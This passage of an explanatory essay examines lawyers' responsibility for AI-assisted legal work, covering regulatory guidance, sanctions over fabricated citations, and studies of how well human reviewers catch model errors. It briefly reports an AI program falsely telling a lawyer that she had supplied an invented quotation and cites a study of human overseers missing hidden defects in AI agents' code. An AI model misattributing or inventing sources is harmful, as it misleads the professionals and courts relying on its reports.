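Two months later the SRA was much blunter in *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice dated 17 August that followed reports from senior judges and self-reports from solicitors. The notice reminds solicitors that AI has no legal personality, so they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. It says they should be sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and helpful to the argument, and that the SRA does not accept reliance on a model as a defence. Solicitors who supervise others may also be in breach if a false citation reaches a court without adequate review. A partner who never used a model could therefore face discipline over an associate's use of it.

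The notice's other main concern is confidentiality, where comparing a model to a junior can mislead. A partner can tell an associate everything about a client because the associate works inside the firm and owes the client the same duty of confidence. A lawyer who tells a model as much may be giving the facts to an outside company, which might store them or use them to improve its product. The SRA wants contractual, technical and organisational safeguards in place first, and warns that paid products can carry this risk as well as free ones. California's proposed rules would treat a lawyer as revealing confidential information if she exposed it to an AI system that created a substantial risk of misuse. Long briefs like Shapiro's may improve a draft, but they make these safeguards more important.

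### The lawyer as a fuse

All these rules assume that the responsible lawyer has some control over the work. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee and runs a legal technology company, warned in the *Law Society Gazette* that lawyers may lose that control. He compares a lawyer in that position to a fuse, which absorbs the failure when the system is under strain but does not direct the current.

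Datoo begins with how firms now divide legal work into tasks and spread them among paralegals, associates, outside providers and AI systems. Responsibility does not spread with the tasks, because the law still requires a named person to sign. As the process becomes faster and more fragmented, that person has less chance to direct it. Suppose a system selects the next procedural step, drafts the pleading and triggers the filing, while a solicitor reviews the work only nominally. She is formally responsible, but Datoo asks whether she is really conducting the litigation or only taking the blame for a process she does not control. The 2007 Act does not specify when an AI system stops being a tool and starts, in substance, to conduct the litigation.

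The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the same danger in other kinds of automation in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

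Most lawyers are better placed than those pilots, who had only minutes to work out what was happening to their aircraft. A lawyer can usually refuse to sign a brief until she has read it. She may also have chosen the system and earned more because of it, in which case it is fair that she bears the risk. The comparison fits much better for an employed solicitor whose firm bought the system, set the number of files she must approve each day and gave her no say in either. She has the same right to refuse, but she might lose her job if she uses it.

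Regulators can already hold the firm responsible, as well as the person who signed. The SRA requires firms to have effective governance, systems and controls, and may act on a serious failure of supervision even if no client suffered direct harm. In both of its fictional cases that ended in a fine, the firm had to pay. The vendor is harder to hold responsible, because the SRA regulates solicitors and law firms. Datoo proposes giving reviewers enough knowledge, authority and time to exercise real judgment. He also asked the SRA for practical examples of how firms should check AI-generated work, which the June guidance did not provide.

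### Firms built around AI

A few English firms have been built around software from the start. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. Before agreeing, it sought assurances about how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect client information, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of fabricated citations. The system may not propose case law, and it needs the client's approval for each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it does.

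These limits kept the model away from a task at which models were particularly unreliable, and prevented it from acting alone. However, the client's approval is only a partial safeguard. A plumber who is owed £2,000 can confirm the amount and decide whether to sue, but he probably can't tell whether the claim form makes the right legal argument, so the firm and its solicitors still have to check that.

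Conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, also has AI-based firms. A commentary on Legal Futures names Keith and Farringdon as two that designed their operations around the technology from the start. The 2007 Act expressly exempts supervised work on preparing property transfers, but only where the worker is "an individual" acting under the direction and supervision of an authorised individual. *Mazur* did not have to decide whether software could qualify. A model is not an individual, so a firm could not rely on this exemption by calling its software a supervised junior. The more natural interpretation is that the authorised person or firm prepares the transfer, using the software as an instrument. This part of the law therefore fits the tool view rather than the junior view, although Parliament wrote the exemption long before language models existed.

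### Whether a lawyer gains anything from either label

Whether a model is called a tool or a junior professional sometimes matters less than the wording of the rules might suggest. When a litigator signs a brief in an American federal court, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into whether existing law supports it, even if an associate drafted it. If the brief cites a case the associate invented, she can't excuse herself just by showing that she usually supervises him well, so calling a model her junior wouldn't help her either.

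The label could matter more for work that no court sees. Suppose the litigator's firm uses a model to summarise 5,000 contracts for a client, and one wrong summary costs the client money. If Rule 5.3 applied to the model, a disciplinary authority would ask whether she had made reasonable efforts to supervise it. If the model is only a tool, the authority would ask whether her own work was as thorough as the job reasonably required. Either way, she would want to show that she had tested the product, written clear instructions, sampled the results and checked the most important contracts more closely. If she had done all this, she would have a decent defence under Opinion 512 without arguing that the model was her assistant.

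Her firm's choice of label could still affect whether she does these things. If lawyers react to the label as some of the managers did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, introducing the model as a new associate may lead them to review its work less carefully, though their duties to the client and the court would stay the same.

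## Fabricated citations in court filings and which check was missing

When judges find a nonexistent case in a brief, they often order the lawyers to explain how it got there. The lawyers' answers are among the most detailed records of how professionals check a model's work. These answers are biased, because the lawyers want to limit their punishment, and judges have disbelieved some of them. But anyone who looks for a fabricated case will find that it doesn't exist, so readers can usually work out who didn't look and whose work they relied on instead.

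In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citations. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, he and a colleague stood by the cases after their opponents and the court questioned them, and filed copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had not corrected the record promptly. His opinion began by listing sources of help that good lawyers properly use, including junior lawyers, law students, encyclopedias and databases, and he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool as well. Castel did not need to decide whether ChatGPT was more like a law student or an encyclopedia, because the lawyer had to ensure that the filing was accurate either way.

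### Asking a model to check a model

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer who practises alone, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case against his client. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla questioned him under oath about how this had happened.

Feldman said he had found cases through Google and then had AI review the brief three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research product with AI features, then used Paxton AI's citation checker, and finally ran the brief through AI again. He suggested that these reviews had introduced the false citations. Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but found the rest of his account incoherent. If the three reviews took place, they either missed 14 nonexistent cases or created some of them.

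Feldman admitted that he had not checked the citations himself. He could have used the two main legal databases at a bar association library, but said he did not have time to go. Failla held that even if his whole account were true, he would have broken Rule 11, the federal rule on what lawyers certify when they sign a filing, because he had cited cases without reading them.

Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, had emailed Feldman a list of the false citations two days after Feldman filed the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft, but MacMull refused and told the court. Feldman's response to the judge then attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article about the case, and his next brief cited another case that did not exist. In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable Avenue, because of his conduct.

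In October Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's fees and costs, according to *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's account of the two rulings. Feldman argued that MacMull's work had been unnecessary. Failla disagreed because courts depend on lawyers to point out other lawyers' false citations. She reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman had limited means.

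A Louisiana lawyer had a person check the first draft of his brief, but not the version he filed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on an American law blog, quotes the judge's order in *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*. The lawyer had Claude write the brief and gave the draft to a human law clerk, who found invented quotations. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations in the filed brief that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of the client's motion.

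A lawyer who has a model revise a brief needs to check the revised version too. The model may replace one invented quotation with another or change other parts of the draft, whereas an associate who learns that a quotation is wrong will normally open the case, copy out the right words and leave the rest as it was. Software that compares the two drafts can show which passages have changed, so the second check may take much less time than the first.

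Human corrections can fail in a similar way. In a Delaware Courts opinion, a judge criticised lawyers who had responded to fabricated quotations by deleting the quotation marks, which left the invented account of the law in the brief.

### Five signatures on two briefs

Having several lawyers sign a brief does not ensure that any of them checks the citations. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs and none of them verified the citations. One, a patent lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, had used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. In one request, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting case law. He did not tell the others he had used it. Judge Julie Robinson publicly admonished all five lawyers and fined four of them a total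 of $12,000.

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Used ChatGPT for research and did not check the results | $5,000 fine and removal from the case |
| Lead lawyer, who ran the main firm | Never looked at them | $3,000 fine and an order to set up checking procedures |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Never read them and was abroad when they were filed | $3,000 fine |
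| Local lawyer in Kansas | Read them on the day they were due but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Associate at the main firm | Drafted other sections and made minor edits to his senior's work | None |

The local lawyer did not check the citations because none of them looked suspicious. He had found and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but ChatGPT's false citations were properly formatted. One included a Kansas case number that ended in a real judge's initials, but the number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson herself had handled.

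Of the 11 cases discussed in her order, that was the only one that did not exist. The others were real, but the brief included made-up quotations from them, misstated the rulings, or both. Software that only checked whether each case existed would have missed most of these errors.

Two lawyers at the main firm argued that they had no reason to suspect a problem because the firm prohibited AI. But the ban did not cover their co-counsel, and Robinson pointed out that a ban without training, enforcement or verification would not prevent a repeat. She was equally unimpressed when the lawyer who had used ChatGPT promised never to use AI to find cases again. She thought his mistakes were not understanding the technology and not checking its results, which the promise did not address.

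Robinson did not fine the associate, because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". Nobody had asked him to check the law, and he would have had to question the work of a much more experienced lawyer. The senior lawyer had brought in the unverified AI research, and the associate was one of the people who might have caught it. A firm that relies on partners to supervise associates' use of AI could have the same problem if nobody checks the partners.

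Courts do not always punish everyone who signs a filing. In another case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania fined the New York lawyer who drafted the filing but not the local lawyer who worked with her. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge was harsher, sanctioning four lawyers across both sides of a contract dispute for failing to verify their citations (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case*, 2026). According to The Straits Times, she fined them $8,000 in total, barred two from her court for two years, and warned local lawyers against acting as a "rubberstamp".

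### A supervisor, a junior and a model

At Pinsent Masons, a large British law firm, the model's output passed through a human junior before reaching the lawyers responsible for the work. The firm had asked the Insolvency and Companies Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement, a routine, unopposed request. The draft order would also have released the outgoing practitioner from liability as a liquidator. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Judge Mullen (2026) recounts asking the firm what power the court had to grant that release.

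A recently qualified solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program answered that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules expressly allowed a release. When Lawyer A asked for the exact wording, it produced a convincing paragraph, but the real rule 12.37(5) deals with who may apply for a transfer. The program's answer also included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website before relying on it. Lawyer A emailed the paragraph to a senior associate as the result of their research, without mentioning AI.

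The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she thought it plausible that Lawyer A had found something she had missed. The supervising partner took the quotation at face value and approved the letter to the court. The senior associate then only skimmed the letter because the partner had already checked it, though neither the partner nor Lawyer A had opened the rule.

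Lawyer A asked the program again and received more warnings, including one that checking would take only a few minutes. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation had come from, the program wrongly replied that Lawyer A had supplied it. Lawyer A sent the letter nine minutes after the last of these messages, with the quotation marks gone, which was the only sign that the warnings had made any difference.

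Mullen looked up the rule, found nothing like the quoted text, and asked the firm to explain. Lawyer A pasted all of rule 12.37 into the program. Its response this time was that the quoted words were not in the rule and that the firm should admit this. Lawyer A instead asked it to explain why the firm had cited the rule. Meanwhile, the senior associate asked Lawyer A where the text had come from and understood that it was a summary. She suggested telling the court that it was a conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z", meaning Lawyer A to fill in the real sources. Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which filled in sources. The firm sent the result to the court, misleading it a second time.

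Mullen publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate, and left further discipline to the SRA, to which the firm had already reported itself. If the firm had explained the first mistake truthfully and apologised, Mullen might have thought it enough for the firm to cover its clients' costs.

The AI system repeatedly expressed doubt, which models often fail to do when they should, but the warnings did not help because only Lawyer A saw them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes the case as a chain of delegation that ended with an AI system. Each step removed information, so the senior associate never saw the warnings and the partner did not know AI had been used. Mullen thought the supervisors should have made clear that juniors must check every AI reference and say whether they had used AI. Supervisors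 could also require a copy of the source with every quotation, which would work even if a junior did not mention using AI.

### How common these cases are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of such cases. The Straits Times reported that his database held 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June 2026, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), has reached 100 cases, but it includes both suspected and confirmed ones.

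Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Someone without legal training may not know how to look up a case, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how professionals supervise a model.

The database probably misses many cases. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and he depends partly on readers to send him examples. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) adds that many fabrications go unnoticed and that judges do not always mention the ones they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, which seldom publish them where researchers can easily find them.

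Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the count cannot show how often such a filing contains a fabrication. Charlotin's figures showed an eightfold rise in a year, according to The Straits Times. The rise could have happened even if models had become more reliable, because more people were using them and courts had learned what to look for. Products are hard to compare for the same reason, since ChatGPT appears in the database more often than specialised legal products but also has many more users.

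The database also contains little information about other kinds of mistakes. If a model overlooks the precedent that best supports the client, that omission puts nothing false in the brief for a judge to find.

### What courts punish

Courts have consistently said that lawyers may use AI but must verify what it produces. Failla wrote that she had no objection to AI "per se", and Robinson quoted an appeals court making a similar point. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact. The court held that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", whether or not AI supplied it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires verification that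 the authorities in a filing exist and are accurately cited. That requirement is weaker than the Sixth Circuit's if it does not also cover whether the authorities support the argument.

Judges have compared AI to both a tool and a junior professional, but the lawyer's duty is the same under either comparison. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers who rely on AI research must check it against authoritative sources, and compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for relying on a trainee's work. Mullen quotes that decision at length, then calls AI "a tool to be used with caution". The Delaware judge wrote that lawyers cannot meet their duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less" on a model.

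Lawyers can also skip the check whether they view AI as a tool or as a junior professional. The *Mata* lawyer took ChatGPT for a search engine, and a senior English prosecutor may have made a similar mistake in 2026. She cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and the *Guardian* understood that it came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a blog post that quotes the newspaper (guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). Someone who reads an AI answer at the top of search results may not think she is delegating anything. The Louisiana lawyer, by contrast, treated Claude much as he might have treated an associate, returning its draft with corrections.

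These cases can't show which view leads to more mistakes, because they don't include lawyers who checked their citations. They do weaken one argument for the tool view, that people check more carefully when they regard the work as their own. Feldman practised alone and signed alone, but he still didn't read the cases he cited, saying he was short of time. In the Kansas case, the patent lawyer who used ChatGPT was caring for two dying relatives and did not ask for an extension. A lawyer can fully accept responsibility for a brief and still file it unchecked if she leaves no time to check it.

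Judges have made the same mistake. Straight Arrow News reports that in 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings full of errors after failing to verify AI output. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so the parties' lawyers have to spot such errors and ask for a correction.

The courts have not settled whether every lawyer who signs a filing must read every case it cites. Robinson held that each signer has a duty to make a reasonable inquiry and cannot delegate it, while the Sixth Circuit's wording might allow one lawyer to read the cases for the whole team. If the litigator with 60 citations has two co-signers, the cautious approach is for each of them to read all 60 cases. At the least, one named lawyer should read every case and record having done so, and the others should look at that record before signing.

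## How well human reviewers catch AI errors, and what checking costs

Most of the lawyers whom courts sanctioned had never looked up what they cited. People who do review a model's work also miss errors, which is a problem for both views because each relies on a person to catch them.

Reviewers miss AI errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a litigator keeps a model's inaccurate summary of a case while the opinion itself is on her desk. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a litigator never looks for an adverse precedent because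 the model's memo did not mention one.

An influential 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced people's failure to catch machine errors mainly to how they divide limited attention, rather than to laziness. A busy person tends to give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling well.

### Trials with wrong advice

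Medicine has the clearest tests, because researchers can plant an error in a model's advice about a case whose diagnosis they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

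Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The physician's first choice was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, their diagnostic reasoning scores differed by about 23 points on the other three.

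Some of that gap may reflect the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the trial had no group that worked without AI. A separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals did include that comparison, and wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.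 The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study doesn't measure the quality of any real product. A partner learns to trust a model in much the same way, by seeing a run of good results before the first bad one.

The evidence from other professions is more limited. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, most managers found fewer than half of the planted errors. In the Minnesota law trial, which had no planted errors, students who began with stronger analyses sometimes made their memos worse by adding the model's revisions, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*.

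Reviewers may also put effort into checking but check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. A litigator could make the same mistake by confirming that all 60 of her cases exist without reading the pages she cites. She would feel that she had checked the brief, but that feeling would be poor evidence that the brief was sound.

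Experiments may exaggerate how readily professionals defer to a model at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. They could not tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison did not test whether physicians would catch a wrong assessment.

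### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In the trial with 44 physicians, half of the altered group's cases contained an error. A good legal product makes serious errors much less often, which makes each one harder to notice. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Studies of radiologists and airport baggage screening have found that people searching for something rare become quicker to decide it is not there.

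*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate. If each reviewer is more likely than not to miss something, a majority of them probably will too.

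A law firm usually needs only one reader, not a majority, to spot a false citation. A second reader should therefore help, but less than if the two readers' misses were independent, because the rarity of false citations makes both readers more likely to miss one. The prevalence effect should also matter less when a lawyer looks up every citation than when she skims a brief for anything suspicious. Skimming depends on her expectations, but looking up every citation will reveal a false one whether or not she expects it.

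Reviewers also have less reason to check carefully when errors are rare. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a theory of this problem by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. As a model improves, a reviewer spends more of her time confirming that correct work is correct, so an employer has to pay more to keep her attentive. A rational employer might even prefer a less reliable model because it keeps reviewers engaged.

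Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version. Suppose the model makes an error with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches it with probability *q*(*e*). The finished work is then correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)), so her effort can raise this probability by at most *p*. If one draft in a thousand contains an error, careful review changes the outcome at most one time in a thousand. An employer who pays a fixed amount for each correct result must therefore raise that amount in proportion to 1/*p* to sustain the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that whenever pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

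The theory assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, which is too bleak a view of most professionals. A litigator who signs a brief also has her licence and reputation at stake, so she has a strong reason to catch false citations even when they are rare. The theory better describes an associate who reviews hundreds of contract summaries that no court will see.

### Whether the reviewer improves on the model

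A reviewer can catch some errors and still leave the work no better overall if she also overrules the model when it is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested for this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content. Most of the systems were older than today's language models.

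Later medical trials fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two newer trials in which physicians with a model did better than those with conventional resources, but again did not clearly beat the model alone.

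Assistance from a model also tends to help people less when the model is wrong, which is when they need help most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that were left to a person because a model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

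These results undermine the assumption that work must be better because a qualified person reviewed it. They do not mean that lawyers should leave the model to work alone. A written test case includes everything relevant, so the physician loses her usual advantage of having met the patient. A lawyer, by contrast, often knows things that she has not told the model, such as what her client would never agree to.

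For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He thinks the policies make matters worse, because they legitimise flawed systems by promising a safeguard that does not work, and they shift blame from the agencies and vendors who chose the system to the employee who operates it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

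*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for human control. The system must respond to the human's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A solicitor's review may meet neither condition if she must approve hundreds of documents a day in a system she did not choose.

Green was writing about governments, which often use algorithms on people who have no say, whereas a client can change lawyers. His objection also applies more to some professional duties than to others. People can reliably look up a citation, so requiring them to do it is a real safeguard. Requiring them to "review the output" of a long research memo may not be, because nobody has shown that reviewers can find what the memo left out.

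### What has helped

Training is the usual remedy, but the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still followed bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. Bad experiences may teach people more than courses do. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But the causation could run the other way, because students who check more will find more fabrications.

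Another remedy is to make reviewers reach their own answer before they see the model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) combined this with links to sources in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and decided whether to change their own.

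The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in about 65% of cases, so committing to an answer first did not fully protect them from CORA's errors.

Physicians were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such decisions, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one passage supported CORA. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer look verified. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. The wrong answers with apparent support may simply have been more plausible, and so harder to resist with or without a citation. Still, a legal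 brief carries the same danger when it cites a real case that does not support its argument.

The default-judgment study suggests that links to sources are still worth having. But a link only makes checking easier. The reader still has to judge whether the passage proves the point, and a better display does not always lead her to do that. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

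Warning reviewers about the specific cases that need attention looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, they saw a score and a red, amber or green light based on the average rating of three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

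The trial may overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers planted the errors instead of using mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, and other models may have found the planted errors fairly easy to spot. Models tend to make the same mistakes when the errors are their own. In Demir's test on court holdings, a second model repeated about half of the first one's errors. A green light on a shared mistake could make a reviewer less careful than no light at all.

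Employers can also change reviewers' incentives. In an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a different reward scheme significantly reduced excessive reliance on AI advice, though it notes that badly designed rewards can distort behaviour. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a random share of the work and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If the share is *ρ* and the bonus is worth *u* to her, she gains from extra effort as long as its burden to her is less than *ρu* times the increase in her chance of catching an error. This incentive does not depend on the model's own error rate, so it remains as the model improves.

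Planted errors may help with reviewers' attention as well as their motivation. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it to 50% in the practice images that gave people feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work. A law firm could copy this by mixing test memos with known errors into an associate's review work. The errors have to resemble the model's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test. The firm must also ensure that no planted error reaches a court.

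### A second model as checker

A firm could also have another model do the first check. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs, altered some of them, and gave 14 model configurations the passage and the cited text. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models caught at least 93% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number within the same case, so that the cited text was on the right subject but did not support the point, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Some of those misses may be harmless, because three legal analysts who labelled a sample of the citations agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

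The models also raised false alarms, and those take time to clear. Suppose ten of the litigator's 60 citations point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs:

| Model | Wrong citations flagged, out of 10 | Good citations flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 25 |

GPT-4o and Gemini catch the same number of bad citations, but with GPT-4o the reviewer also has to reread half of the good ones. Newer models may do better on both counts, though in the test newer or larger models did not always beat older or smaller ones.

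Checking is harder for an agent that searches for the sources itself. Liu and colleagues built one on GPT-5, and it caught 84.4% of the errors they had inserted into excerpts from briefs. Its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers are hard to find outside commercial databases.

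A model used as a checker can also invent errors. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked a model to find them. It found half of them in single documents but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported invented errors, such as a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents. They recommend small batches and software that confirms every reported finding against the source text. With those precautions, a second model is an inexpensive way to find some errors, but a reviewer still needs to check the cases when it reports none.

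### When delegation pays

Since reviewers miss errors and checking takes time, a lawyer needs some way to decide whether a model saves her anything. Delegation costs the time she spends on briefing and checking, plus the expected cost of repairing the errors she catches, plus the expected loss from the errors she misses:

cost of delegating = *b* + *v* + *p* × *d* × *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Here *b* is briefing time, *v* is checking time, *p* is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that she catches it, *r* is the repair time, and *L* is the loss if she misses it. Delegating is worthwhile if the total is less than the time she would take to do the work herself plus the expected loss from her own errors.

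Suppose a memo would take a professional 5 hours to write herself. Briefing the model takes 0.25 hours, and checking its draft takes 2 hours. The draft has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, which takes 1 hour to repair if she catches it and does harm equivalent to 40 hours of work if she misses it. All these numbers are invented.

| Errors caught | Briefing and checking | Expected repair | Expected loss from missed errors | Total hours |
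|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.15 | 6.00 | 8.40 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 0.24 | 2.40 | 4.89 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 3.72 |

If she never makes mistakes herself, delegation is barely worthwhile when she catches 80% of the AI's errors, and it stops being worthwhile below about 79%. But she does make mistakes. If her own memo had a 5% chance of an equally serious error, doing the work herself would take the equivalent of 7 hours once that risk is included, and delegation would be worthwhile as long as she caught more than about 62% of the AI's errors. Leaving out human error therefore understates the value of delegation, while assuming that she catches nearly everything overstates it. Many reviewers in the experiments caught less than 62%.

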